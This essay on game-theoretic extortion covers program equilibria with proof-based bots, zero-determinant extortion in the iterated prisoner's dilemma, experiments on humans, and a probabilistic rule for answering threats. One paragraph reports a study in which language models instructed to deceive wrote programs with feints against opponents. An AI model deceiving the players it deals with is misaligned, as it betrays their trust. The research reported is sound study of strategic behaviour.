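No program does best against every opponent, because an opponent can punish any feature of a program's code. For example, Barasz and colleagues describe a TrollBot that cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot. FairBot and PrudentBot both fail that test. Yudkowsky made an exception for opponents like TrollBot in his argument about rocks.

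### What the players can enforce

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem showing that cooperation is only one of many possible equilibria. Any outcome that the players can produce by choosing their actions, with or without randomising, is the outcome of some program equilibrium if it gives each player at least their security level. A player's security level, which Tennenholtz calls the "threat point", is the highest payoff that the player can guarantee whatever the others do.

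The proof extends the copy-checking program. Both players submit the same program, which specifies an outcome and plays its owner's part in it if the opponent's text is identical. If the text differs, the program plays a strategy that holds the opponent to the security level. A player who submits a different program gets at most that level, and so gains nothing. An equilibrium also can't give a player less than the security level, because the player could submit a program that ignores the opponent and guarantees that level.

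Averboukh's theorem has the same kind of proof, but there the leader picks the outcome and only the follower has a guarantee, whereas here both players have a guarantee and neither player picks the outcome.

| Game | Baron's security level | Countess's security level | Some equilibrium outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blackmail** | 0 | −100 | (0, 0) and (10, −10) |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1 | 1 | (1, 1), (3, 3), (13/3, 1) and (1, 13/3) |
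| **Nuclear prisoner's dilemma** | −100 | −100 | Every outcome in the matrix, including (3, 3), (5, 0) and (0, 5) |

The programs reach (13/3, 1) in the plain dilemma when the countess's always cooperates with the baron's, which defects with probability ⅔. This is the limit of the randomised extortion available to the baron in Armstrong's model. If she submits a different program, his defects, and she still gets at most 1.

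The bomb lowers both security levels to −100, so (5, 0) also becomes an equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the baron's program defects if the countess has submitted the program that gives in, and otherwise sets off the bomb. Mutual bombing is also an equilibrium.

Reading code therefore makes cooperation possible without favouring it over extortion. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe the same difficulty in repeated games, where a folk theorem also leaves players a vast number of equilibria to choose from. Barasz and colleagues note that in games other than the prisoner's dilemma, programs like FairBot turn the game into a coordination or bargaining problem without resolving it.

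*Factors of extortion scenarios* considers a threatener and a target who can simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee a refusal and make no threat, or the target might give in after foreseeing that the threatener will carry out the threat. Both outcomes are equally plausible according to the essay, so it remains unclear whether visible source code helps the threatener or the target. If only one player can predict the other, the player who can't predict may have the advantage, because the other player will foresee any commitment they make.

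Hiding the code would prevent both extortion and cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues proved this for programs that receive only partial information about each other. If each player can change what their program does without changing what the opponent's program observes, and neither player randomises, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. These are (0, 0) in the blackmail game and (1, 1) in the plain dilemma. In Schelling's example, a secret ballot likewise prevents both coercion and trade.

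### Writing a prudent extorter

An extorter can use proofs instead of comparing texts. One unconditional extorter searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, defects if it finds one, and otherwise sets off the bomb. It forms an equilibrium at (5, 0) with a program that always cooperates, because no program can get more than 0 against the extorter.

The commenter on *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* who proposed the prudent extorter described its behaviour but did not write a program for it. Such a program could be modelled on PrudentBot, with the unconditional extorter instead of DefectBot as the test case.

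1. Search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with this program, and for a proof, using the stronger axioms, that it would not cooperate with the unconditional extorter. If both exist, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, search for a proof that the opponent would cooperate with the unconditional extorter. If one exists, treat the opponent as a victim: defect if it provably cooperates with this program, and set off the bomb if not.
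3. In all other cases, defect.

| Opponent | Prudent extorter's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 5 | 0 |
| **Always defects** | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 3 |
| **Another prudent extorter** | 3 | 3 |
| **Unconditional extorter** | −100 | −100 |

FairBot counts as a program that refuses extortion because it defects against the unconditional extorter, which never cooperates. Mutual cooperation then follows from Löb's theorem, as it does for PrudentBot.

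If the program looked for victims first, it and FairBot would both defect. The program would cooperate only after that search had failed, so FairBot would have to prove that the search fails, which it cannot do in Peano arithmetic alone.

Victims that give in selectively are harder to exploit than a program that always cooperates. Suppose the countess's program gives in if it can prove, using the stronger axioms, that the opponent would bomb DefectBot, and otherwise behaves like FairBot. It gives in to the unconditional extorter. But the prudent extorter leaves DefectBot alone, so her program detects no threat and defects. The prudent extorter has proved that her program gives in to extortion, so it sets off the bomb.

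The countess might have her program look directly for a proof of the sentence "if this program does not cooperate, the opponent will set off the bomb". This test fails because her program would cooperate with every opponent, even DefectBot. Let A be "the countess's program cooperates". If A had a proof, her sentence would have one too, because an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. Her program would find that proof and cooperate. Peano arithmetic therefore proves □A → A, and so, by Löb's theorem, it proves A.

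The prudent extorter also has no good reply to the unconditional one. It could give in to any opponent that provably bombs DefectBot, and so get 0 instead of −100. But two prudent extorters with this rule would each prove that the other gives in to extortion. Each would then treat the other as a victim, neither would cooperate, and both would set off their bombs.

A countess who expects to meet the prudent extorter has no reason to submit a program that gives in. The prudent extorter cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with it, so she can get at most 3, and she gets it by refusing extortion and returning cooperation. Two prudent extorters therefore form an equilibrium at (3, 3). Prudent extorters exploit only programs whose authors did not expect them or were more worried about unconditional extorters.

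All of this assumes that the programs can search through proofs of any length. Duclaux and colleagues found that when proof length is limited, a program may be unable to prove that another program's search fails, even when it does fail. In one of their examples, a program cooperates with everyone except one particular opponent, which it identifies by searching for a proof. When it meets a FairBot with the same limit, its search fails and it cooperates. FairBot will also cooperate only if it can prove, within its own limit, that the other program's search fails, and nobody knows whether it can.

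The prudent extorter's first step has the same problem, because FairBot refuses an extorter only because its proof search fails. The prudent extorter could allow longer proofs in this step, but how much longer they must be depends on an unsolved problem about the length of consistency proofs. If the limit on proof length is too low, the prudent extorter will defect against programs it was supposed to cooperate with.

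### Running the opponent's program

Programs can also predict each other by simulation. If each ran the other, neither would finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise simulates how the opponent would play against it and copies that move. Suppose the probability is 1%. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates without running a simulation, which takes about a hundred levels on average. Every program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate.

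This program resists the randomised extortion that worked against the countess in Armstrong's model. Suppose the baron's program defects 60% of the time, whatever the opponent does. A countess who knew this probability but could not see the draw would defect. Oesterheld's program runs the baron's code once and copies its move, so it cooperates about 41% of the time. The baron then gets about 2.06 on average, less than the 3 he would get by always cooperating.

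However, a player can use the same technique to support extortion. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) generalized Oesterheld's program so that it simulates a whole history of earlier rounds and responds to it. They proved that programs that share a source of random numbers can support any feasible outcome that gives every player more than the others could hold that player to. In the nuclear dilemma, this includes (5, 0). In the plain dilemma, it excludes (13/3, 1), which gives the countess exactly her security level, but includes (4.2, 1.2). Without shared random numbers, simulation cannot support every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows, and nobody yet knows exactly which ones it can.

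### Which programs spread

One way to choose among equilibria is to ask which programs would become common if successful ones multiplied. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs playing a prisoner's dilemma without bombs. The programs included one that always cooperates, one that always defects and a limited FairBot. Although mutual defection was an equilibrium, every population ended in full cooperation. In some, only FairBot survived, but in most it coexisted with unconditional cooperators and a program that cooperates with anyone who cooperates with unconditional cooperators. These results depend on an assumption about two matches whose outcomes the researchers could not settle. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation.

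Cooperation also depended on how much the programs could learn about each other. In one series of simulations, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure that the opponent was of a suitable kind. Every equilibrium was mutual defection when the information they received removed 47% of their uncertainty about the opponent's identity, but every population cooperated when it removed 48%.

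None of the eight programs can threaten anything worse than defection, so these results show that cooperation can win against defection but don't test it against extortion. Suppose programs could also use bombs, and a population contains only unconditional cooperators and unconditional extorters, with shares *c* and *u*. A cooperator gets 3*c* on average, and an extorter gets 5*c* − 100*u*. These are equal when *u* is 2/102, so the population settles at about 2% extorters. A few FairBots could not spread in this population because the extorters would bomb them, leaving them with an average of only about 0.98, compared with about 2.94 for cooperators.

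Prudent extorters could spread. While they are rare, they do as well as the unconditional extorters, exploiting the same cooperators and suffering the same explosions. But two prudent extorters get 3 each when they meet, whereas an unconditional extorter gets −100 from meeting either kind. As prudent extorters become more common, they replace the unconditional extorters and then the cooperators, until only prudent extorters are left and they all cooperate. This result depends on which programs are present at the start and on proof searches being long enough for prudent extorters to recognize each other.

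Players can also adjust their programs gradually. In Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), *Parametric Open Source Games*, each player sets a number that makes their own program more likely to cooperate as it rises. It also influences the opponent's program, by a factor γ. Each player keeps changing their number in whichever direction raises their own payoff. With the standard payoffs, players who start near even odds of cooperating move towards cooperation if γ is above

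(5 + 1 − 3 − 0)/(3 + 5 − 1 − 0) = 3/7,

and towards defection if it is below.

This result assumes that both programs are equally responsive. Suppose instead that the baron's program responds strongly to the countess's number while hers ignores his. By the same calculation, she moves towards cooperation, because cooperating makes his program cooperate more, while he moves towards defection, because defecting does not make her program cooperate less. Both players cooperate only if each program responds to the other, as in the case where the countess cooperated only with a copier.

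Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write the programs. Two models played ten matches, and each could read the program the other had used in the previous match. Some models were told to deceive their opponent where this would help. Only these wrote programs containing feints, but they did not score much higher than their opponents. In a separate test, models had to predict from a program's code whether it would keep cooperating with a cooperator. The best models were right 88% of the time, but models did significantly worse on programs that made random choices, the kind an extorter needs in the plain dilemma.

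If two players submit programs aimed at different equilibria, they may get an outcome that neither wanted. When two unconditional extorters meet, for example, both set off their bombs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes that programs renegotiate in such cases. Each program specifies which outcomes, better for both players, its player would accept in place of a bad one. The two extorters could then replace (−100, −100) with (1, 1). But if the baron's program accepted that replacement from everyone, the countess could refuse his demand and get 1, so he would lose his power to extort her. He can keep that power if the replacements he accepts depend on her program, for instance if he offers mutual defection only to other extorters.

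## Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Players who cannot read each other's code may still learn about each other by playing repeatedly. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players play the same game for many rounds, and each wants the highest average payoff per round. The best-known strategy is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and many people concluded that fairness is an advantage. In *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson found that tit for tat belongs to a family of strategies that also includes extortion. They showed how one player can force the other to accept a fixed share of the gains from cooperation.

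### Four probabilities

A memory-one strategy depends only on what happened in the previous round. If the baron uses one, it consists of four probabilities of cooperating:

- *p*₁ after both players cooperated;
- *p*₂ after he cooperated and the countess defected;
- *p*₃ after he defected and she cooperated;
- *p*₄ after both defected.

Tit for tat, for example, is (1, 0, 1, 0). The countess gains nothing by remembering more rounds than he does, because Press and Dyson proved that any strategy with a longer memory yields the same payoffs against him as some memory-one strategy.

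Let *v*₁ to *v*₄ be the long-run shares of rounds that end in each of these four ways. The baron cooperates in a share *v*₁ + *v*₂ of the rounds. We can also work out this share from his strategy, as *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + *p*₃*v*₃ + *p*₄*v*₄. The two results must agree, so

(*p*₁ − 1)*v*₁ + (*p*₂ − 1)*v*₂ + *p*₃*v*₃ + *p*₄*v*₄ = 0.

The countess can change the shares, but this equation holds whatever she does. The players' average payoffs are weighted sums of the same four shares. The baron can therefore pick his probabilities so that the left side equals some combination of the two payoffs, which forces that combination to be zero. Press and Dyson derived the result from a determinant that the baron can set to zero, so they called these zero-determinant strategies.

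### The extortion formula

Let *B* and *C* be the average payoffs of the baron and the countess. Mutual defection gives each player 1, so their surpluses over mutual defection are *B* − 1 and *C* − 1. An extortionate strategy enforces

*B* − 1 = χ(*C* − 1),

where χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. Suppose the baron wants three times her surplus. For each outcome of a round, he subtracts three times her surplus from his own and divides the result by 26. In the first two rows he then adds 1, because the equation above contains *p*₁ − 1 and *p*₂ − 1.

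| Previous round | His surplus | Her surplus | His minus three times hers | His probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| **Only he cooperated** | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| **Only she cooperated** | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| **Both defected** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities are about 0.85, 0.5, 0.27 and 0, so all lie between 0 and 1. Any divisor of 13 or more would also work.

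If the countess always cooperates, the baron cooperates in some share *x* of the rounds. He does so with probability 11/13 after a round in which he cooperated and 7/26 after one in which he defected, so

*x* = (11/13)*x* + (7/26)(1 − *x*),

which gives *x* = 7/11. His average payoff is 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73. Hers is 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Their surpluses are 30/11 and 10/11, so his is three times hers. He would get the same payoffs in a single game with the randomised tactic of defecting against a cooperator with probability 4/11. As χ rises, the payoffs approach 13/3 and 1, which are also the limits of that tactic.

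With an extortion factor of 1, the differences in the fourth column become 0, −5, 5 and 0. If the baron divides these by 5, his probabilities are 1, 0, 1 and 0, which is tit for tat. This strategy guarantees that both players get the same average payoff, though that payoff may be as low as 1.

The biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin added generous strategies, which enforce *B* − 3 = χ(*C* − 3). If the players fall short of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation, the generous player bears the larger part of the loss. When χ = 3, one such strategy is (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11).

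A player can also fix the other's payoff at any level from 1 to 3. Press and Dyson suggest that two players who both know this could agree to set each other's payoff at 3. Neither would then gain by defecting.

### Why a learner gives in

Suppose the countess makes small changes to her own probabilities and keeps those that raise her average payoff, without considering why the baron acts as he does. Since his surplus is always three times hers, each change she keeps raises his average payoff three times as much as hers.

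She has a reason to start cooperating even if she has always defected. Suppose she cooperates once after mutual defection and then goes back to defecting. She gets 0 instead of 1 in that round. With probability 7/26 the baron cooperates in the next round, and after each round in which she exploits him he cooperates again with probability ½. If he starts, he therefore cooperates for two rounds on average, and she gets 5 instead of 1 in each. Her expected gain is

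7/26 × 2 × 4 − 1 = 15/13.

The learner therefore becomes more willing to cooperate after mutual defection, and further small improvements lead her to always cooperate. This happened in every simulation Press and Dyson ran, though they did not prove that it always does. With an extortion factor of 5, the extorter ended with a score of 3.94 and the learner with 1.59.

Once the countess always cooperates, the baron could get 5 in every round by defecting, at least until she learned to stop cooperating. To keep her cooperating, he has to cooperate in seven rounds out of eleven, so his extortion includes a promise to cooperate some of the time.

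### Refusing the ultimatum

If the countess understands what the baron is doing, she can refuse by always defecting, which leaves both of them with 1. This costs her 0.91 per round compared with giving in, and it costs him 2.73. Press and Dyson compare her position to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. (The countess could also accept an unfair proposal with a calculated probability, low enough to make it unprofitable.)

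Refusing can benefit the countess if the baron notices and lowers his demand. But if he has fixed his strategy permanently, refusing only hurts her. In an essay in *Inference* (2021), Press recalled Dyson's joke that "the winning strategy is to go to lunch." A baron who fixes his strategy and leaves has committed himself in the same way as the blackmailer in Armstrong's model.

A commenter on a Less Wrong post by teageegeepea pointed out that a baron who stays to bargain is no longer using a memory-one strategy. If he plans to change his demand after a hundred rounds of resistance, his strategy has a memory of a hundred rounds. Full cooperation is the countess's best reply to a fixed extorter, but it may not be her best reply to a baron who might change his demand.

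Two extorters cannot both succeed. If each demands three times the other's surplus, then *B* − 1 = 3(*C* − 1) and *C* − 1 = 3(*B* − 1). Together these give *B* − 1 = 9(*B* − 1), so both surpluses must be zero. Neither extorter cooperates after mutual defection, so once both have defected, they defect forever.

This makes extortion a poor strategy in a large population. Stewart and Plotkin ran a tournament of about twenty strategies, in which an extorter with a factor of 2 came second in the number of opponents it outscored but second to last in total points. Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, explains that tit for tat never outscores an opponent in a long match, but does well in total because so many of its matches are high-scoring.

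Extorters can nevertheless help cooperation spread, as Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund argued in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012). In a population that always defects, a lone cooperator gets 0 while everyone else gets 1. If extorters with a factor of 3 replace the defectors, the extorters still get 1 from each other, but a lone cooperator now gets 1.91, so cooperation can spread.

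The mathematician Ethan Akin thinks a victim can answer extortion with a threat of her own. In a letter to *Inference* (2021), he described "good" strategies. If an opponent gets at least 3 against one of these, both players get exactly 3. If the countess uses a good strategy that also sometimes forgives defection, both players get less than 3 until the baron stops extorting her. Press thinks the extorter's threat is stronger. Akin considers the countess's threat more credible, because she can never get 3 by submitting, while the baron can give them both 3 by changing his strategy.

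### People against programs

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports the first experiment on whether people submit to extortion. Sixty biology students in Germany each played 60 rounds against one of four programs, without knowing how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program. Each point in the standard matrix was worth ten cents, so mutual cooperation earned each player 30 cents.

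| Program | Factor | Probabilities of cooperating | Students | Program's average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong extortion** | 3 | 0.692, 0, 0.538, 0 | 16 | 19.2 cents |
| **Mild extortion** | 1.5 | 0.857, 0, 0.786, 0 | 14 | 20.8 cents |
| **Mild generosity** | 1.5 | 1, 0.077, 1, 0.154 | 14 | 23.5 cents |
| **Strong generosity** | 3 | 1, 0.182, 1, 0.364 | 16 | 23.7 cents |

Students would have earned the most money against all four programs by cooperating in every round. The strong extorter would then have earned about 37 cents per round. Both extorters earned more than their opponents, but they earned less than either generous program because students cooperated in only 34.2% of rounds against the extorters, compared with 67.7% against the generous programs. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53.0% in the first ten rounds to 76.0% in the last ten. Cooperation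 with the extorters rose from 30.3% to 39.7%, which was not statistically significant.

Refusal cost the students money. Those who faced the strong extorter earned an average of about 13 cents per round, excluding a participation fee, but would have earned about 19 by cooperating fully. Each ten-percentage-point drop in a student's cooperation rate reduced the student's earnings by about 1.1 cents per round and the strong extorter's by 2.9. Hilbe and colleagues interpreted the students' refusal as costly punishment, and more than half the students said afterwards that a concern for equality had influenced their decisions.

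The students might instead have had too little time to discover that cooperating would raise their payoffs. Hilbe and colleagues doubted this, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) compared the data with simulated learners and reached a similar conclusion. A learner that cared only about its own payoff learned to cooperate with both the strong extorter and the strongly generous program. A learner that also tried to reduce inequality cooperated less with the extorter, as the students had done.

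In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) assigned 256 students to play against the strong extorter or the strongly generous program for at least 60 or at least 500 rounds. They told half of the students that they were facing a fixed computer program.

Extortion earned more than generosity only when students played 500 rounds and knew their opponent was a program. In that case the extorter averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous program 2.26. Students' cooperation with the extorter rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred. When students played 500 rounds without knowing their opponent was a program, their cooperation with the extorter fell over time, and generosity earned more.

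Time alone therefore did not make people submit. But the students who knew about the program had reason to give in, since they could not change its strategy by resisting and may not have cared about fairness towards a machine. Wang and colleagues left open whether people would respond the same way to a human with a fixed strategy, the case that resembles the countess facing a committed baron.

Human extorters can succeed if they have some other advantage. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski let one member of each group replace another. Of 29 players with this power, 13 became extorters. They averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who did not extort. The extorters' partners averaged 16.1. A partner who resisted risked losing a place in the game as well as the gains from cooperation.

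Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, studied extorters who could win a bonus for outscoring their partners. The bonus made the extorters harder to discipline, and some partners eventually gave up resisting. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort each other in several kinds of repeated game, but succeed only where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts destroyed cooperation.

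### Strategies that resist extortion

Press and Dyson fixed the extorter's strategy and let the victim adapt. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) fixed the victim's strategy and let the extorter adapt. They call a fixed strategy unbending if an extorter who faces it earns less as he raises his extortion factor. Against such a strategy, he does best to lower the factor towards 1, which amounts to playing fairly.

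Generous zero-determinant strategies are unbending. Suppose the countess uses one with a factor of 3, so that 3 − *C* = 3(3 − *B*), while the baron enforces *B* − 1 = χ(*C* − 1). Solving the two equations gives

*B* = (7χ − 1)/(3χ − 1).

The table compares this strategy with always cooperating, with the baron's payoff first.

| Baron's extortion factor | Countess always cooperates | Countess uses the generous strategy |
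|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **2** | 3.5, 2.25 | 2.6, 1.8 |
| **3** | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.5, 1.5 |
| **Limit as the factor rises** | 4.33, 1 | 2.33, 1 |

The baron gains by demanding more if the countess always cooperates, but demanding more hurts him if she uses the generous strategy. However, if he never lowers his factor from 3, she gets 1.5 with the generous strategy, less than the 1.91 she would get by always cooperating.

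Another unbending strategy is the PSO Gambler, which researchers found by automated search and which has cooperation probabilities of about (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12). An extorter with a factor of 2 scores 2.0 against the Gambler, which scores 1.5, but both would score 3 if the extorter played fairly. When Chen and Fu simulated a population of 100 players, extortion almost disappeared under strong selection, while the Gambler and generous strategies became more common than average. In a population of two, the extorter had the advantage because it only had to outscore one opponent. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) reports that the Gambler also protects cooperation when players interact only with their neighbours, and that the number of Gamblers hardly changes as extorters become greedier.

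Unbending strategies also influence other kinds of learner. In *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023), Chen and Fu considered a learner whose probability of cooperating depends on the opponent's last move. In their game, each player can pay a cost to give the other a larger benefit. If the benefit is at least about 1.62 times the cost, the learner does best against one class of unbending strategies by always returning cooperation. But a learner that starts out hostile may never discover this, because against some of these strategies small changes lead it back to constant defection.

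In each of these models, the player with the fixed strategy has the informational advantage. A fixed extorter can make an adaptive countess submit, and a fixed unbending countess can make an adaptive baron play fairly. Chen and Fu found that when both players adapted, the unbending player could still bring about fairness if she kept some of her resistance. They acknowledge that in practice a player may not recognise extortion in time to resist it, and may give up too soon.

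### Blackmail in a single encounter

The countess is better protected in the repeated game than she is against blackmail. She can guarantee herself a payoff of 1 by defecting, and even a successful extorter leaves her with more than that, so the players are only disputing how to share a gain. A committed blackmailer, by contrast, leaves her worse off whether or not she pays.

Punishing a blackmailer also takes a larger sacrifice relative to the harm it does him. If the countess refuses an extorter with a factor of 3, he loses three times as much as she does. If she refuses a blackmailer who then reveals the affair, she loses 90 compared with paying, while he loses 110 compared with being paid. The students gave up a few cents per round, so their behavior is weak evidence of what someone would do when a single refusal could be ruinous.

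Repetition also lets the baron's victim test his commitment. She can refuse for ten rounds, see whether he lowers his demand, and go back to cooperating if he doesn't. A blackmailer can reveal a secret only once, so a victim who refuses to pay as a test cannot change her mind after he reveals it. He also cannot learn from her earlier refusals that she will never pay.

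## Giving in with a calculated probability

A victim who cannot refuse a blackmailer as a test can still decide at random whether to give in. In Schelling's game, the blackmailer did better by threatening a lottery than by threatening certain exposure, and a victim can use a lottery too. Yudkowsky proposed a rule of this kind for people who receive unfair offers, and Mikhail Samin extended it to threats in a 2024 post on Less Wrong. The victim usually gives in, but refuses just often enough that the blackmailer gains slightly less on average than he would have from a fair outcome.

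### The rule

Yudkowsky explained the rule in an online novel, where older children teach it to younger ones as the solution to the ultimatum game. In Samin's version, the players divide $10. Rejecting anything below $5 is the simplest way to encourage fair offers, but it leaves both players with nothing when one offers $4, even if that player thought the offer was fair.

Under Yudkowsky's rule, the receiver accepts $4 with a probability just under 5/6. The offerer keeps $6 when she accepts, so he gets just under $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, less than he would get by offering half. She gets about $3.33 on average. She accepts an offer of $1 with a probability just under 5/9, which again gives him just under $5 on average. The children in Yudkowsky's story see a rejection as a way to ensure that nobody gains by distorting their own idea of what is fair, not as a punishment.

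A commenter suggested the simpler rule of accepting with a probability equal to the share on offer. The offerer then also does best by offering half. But the receiver rejects even a fair offer half the time and accepts $4 only 40% of the time. Samin replied that under Yudkowsky's rule, the receiver accepts unfair offers as often as possible without making them profitable.

The same calculation works for threats. Let *a* be what the person making the demand gets if the target gives in, *r* what he gets if she refuses, and *f* what he would get from a fair outcome. If she gives in with probability *p*, his demand is unprofitable when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*r* < *f*, or

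*p* < (*f* − *r*)/(*a* − *r*).

Samin applied this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, each gets −100. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each an average of 2, which Samin took as the fair outcome. Suppose one driver commits to going straight. The other then swerves with a probability of 97%, just below the limit of 102/105. The committed driver gets 5 × 0.97 − 100 × 0.03 = 1.85 on average, less than the 2 from the coin toss. The other driver averages about −4, which is worse than the −1 from always swerving but far better than the −100 from never swerving.

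### The baron's demands

In the blackmail game, the fair outcome for the baron is presumably the 0 he gets if he makes no threat. If mutual cooperation is fair in the nuclear dilemma with a bomb worth −100, his fair outcome there is 3. The table also includes the baron who extorts the countess in the plain dilemma by defecting 60% of the time when she cooperates.

| Demand | His payoff if she gives in, and if she refuses | Fair payoff for him | Limit on her probability of giving in | Her average payoff at the limit | Her payoff if she always gave in |
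|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blackmail** | 10, −100 | 0 | 10/11 (90.9%) | −18.2 | −10 |
| **Nuclear blackmail** | 5, −100 | 3 | 103/105 (98.1%) | −1.9 | 0 |
| **Randomised extortion** | 4.2, 1 | 3 | 5/8 (62.5%) | 1.13 | 1.2 |

If the baron blackmails her anyway, the countess pays 10 most of the time and loses 100 about one time in eleven, for an average loss of 200/11. In the nuclear dilemma, she gets 0 when she yields and loses 100 about two times in 105, for an average loss of 200/105.

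The rule makes refusing threats worthwhile even when many more barons blackmail everyone. Suppose a fraction *m* of barons do so, and the rest threaten only when it is profitable. As before, always refusing is better than always paying only if *m* is below 10%. A countess who follows the rule loses about 18.2*m* on average, which is better than paying 10 to every baron if *m* is below 55%. In the nuclear dilemma, the corresponding limit rises from about 2.9% to about 61%.

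Her threat to refuse is also a weaker deterrent. A baron who cannot tell countesses apart loses 100 whenever he threatens one who always refuses, but almost nothing on average when he threatens one who follows the rule. If even a few other countesses always pay, he profits by threatening everyone. If half the countesses always pay, the others would have to pay with a probability below 9/11, or about 82%, to deter him. Each of those others would then lose about 26 whenever a baron threatened her, and most of the benefit would go to other people.

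### Cooperation under the rule

The rule does not interfere with mutual cooperation. A baron who commits to copying the countess gets 3 when she cooperates, which is no more than his fair share, so she cooperates with certainty. She begins to refuse only when a demand would give him more than 3.

The rule also works against the randomising baron, who passed the earlier tests for threats but takes more than a fair share of the gains from cooperation. If he defects with probability *q* when she cooperates, then under the rule she cooperates with a probability just under 1/(1 + *q*), so he gets less than 3 on average whatever *q* he chooses. She loses little by refusing him, because she gets 1 instead of 1.2.

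However, this works only if the fair outcome is available to the baron. If he cannot show the countess that he is copying her, then without a threat both will defect and he will get 1, so a threat that brings him almost 3 is worth making. To deter him, she has to yield with a probability below 101/105, or about 96%, which lowers her average payoff under a threat to −3.8.

### Disagreements about fairness

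Yudkowsky's rule uses the fair outcome as its baseline, rather than a default or an equilibrium. Where an equal split is not the obvious choice, Samin suggests that people might rely on intuition or on a formula such as the Shapley value, which pays each member of a group according to how much they add. Two players with different ideas of fairness can still agree most of the time.

The cost rises with the size of the disagreement. Suppose someone offers $5 out of $10 to a player who sincerely believes she is due $7. She thinks he should get $3, so she accepts with a probability just under 3/5. If she believes she is due $9, the probability falls to about 1/5.

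One commenter asked whether players should adjust their ideas of fairness when others keep rejecting their offers. Adjusting lets a stubborn opponent push them towards a worse deal, but the commenter suspected that without it, the rule might waste almost as much in complicated situations as never giving in. Samin replied that adjusting makes sense for children who are learning together, as in Yudkowsky's story, but that adults dealing with strangers should not adjust, and certainly not towards an unequal division.

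Formulas for fairness can also depend on threats. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* explains that several standard solutions derive each player's share from contests in which opposing groups each try to maximise their own payoff minus the other's. One of these solutions, the CoCo value, first gives each of two players half of the highest total they can reach together. It then transfers to the stronger player half of the difference that player could guarantee in such a contest.

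With Armstrong's payoffs, the baron cannot guarantee himself a higher payoff than the countess's, because revealing the affair hurts both lovers equally. Their highest combined payoff is 0, so the CoCo value gives each of them 0. But if revealing the affair cost him only 50, he could guarantee himself a payoff 50 higher than hers, and the CoCo value would have the countess pay him 25. A countess who accepted this as fair would give in to blackmail every time, so her standard of fairness has to exclude what the baron could gain by threatening her.

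### Hidden payoffs and repeated demands

To calculate her probability, the countess needs to know what the baron would lose by carrying out his threat. If he would lose *K*, her limit is *K*/(10 + *K*), which rises with *K*, so he has a reason to exaggerate his loss. If he would lose 100 but convinces her that he would lose 10,000, she pays 99.9% of the time, and his average profit is about 9.9. In Armstrong's model, the baron could add the destruction of his palace and his dogs to the threat at no cost. He would profit from a countess who follows the rule even if he only pretended that he would destroy them.

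Samin advises refusing outright if one knows nothing about the other player's payoffs, and otherwise keeping the probability of giving in low enough to be certain that the threat is not profitable. A commenter warned that this could go badly for someone who treats a bank's repossession notice as a threat. Samin agreed that a lender who would repossess the house for its own benefit is not making a threat, unless somebody gave it that preference to extract payments.

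Repeated offers can defeat the rule. In Yudkowsky's story, the children divide twelve sweets, so a fair share is six. Suppose one player first demands eleven and asks for one fewer after each refusal. If the other player judges every offer separately, she accepts the first with a probability of about 6/11, the next with about 6/10, and so on, up to an even split, which she always accepts. The first player gets about 10.3 of the twelve sweets on average (72/7).

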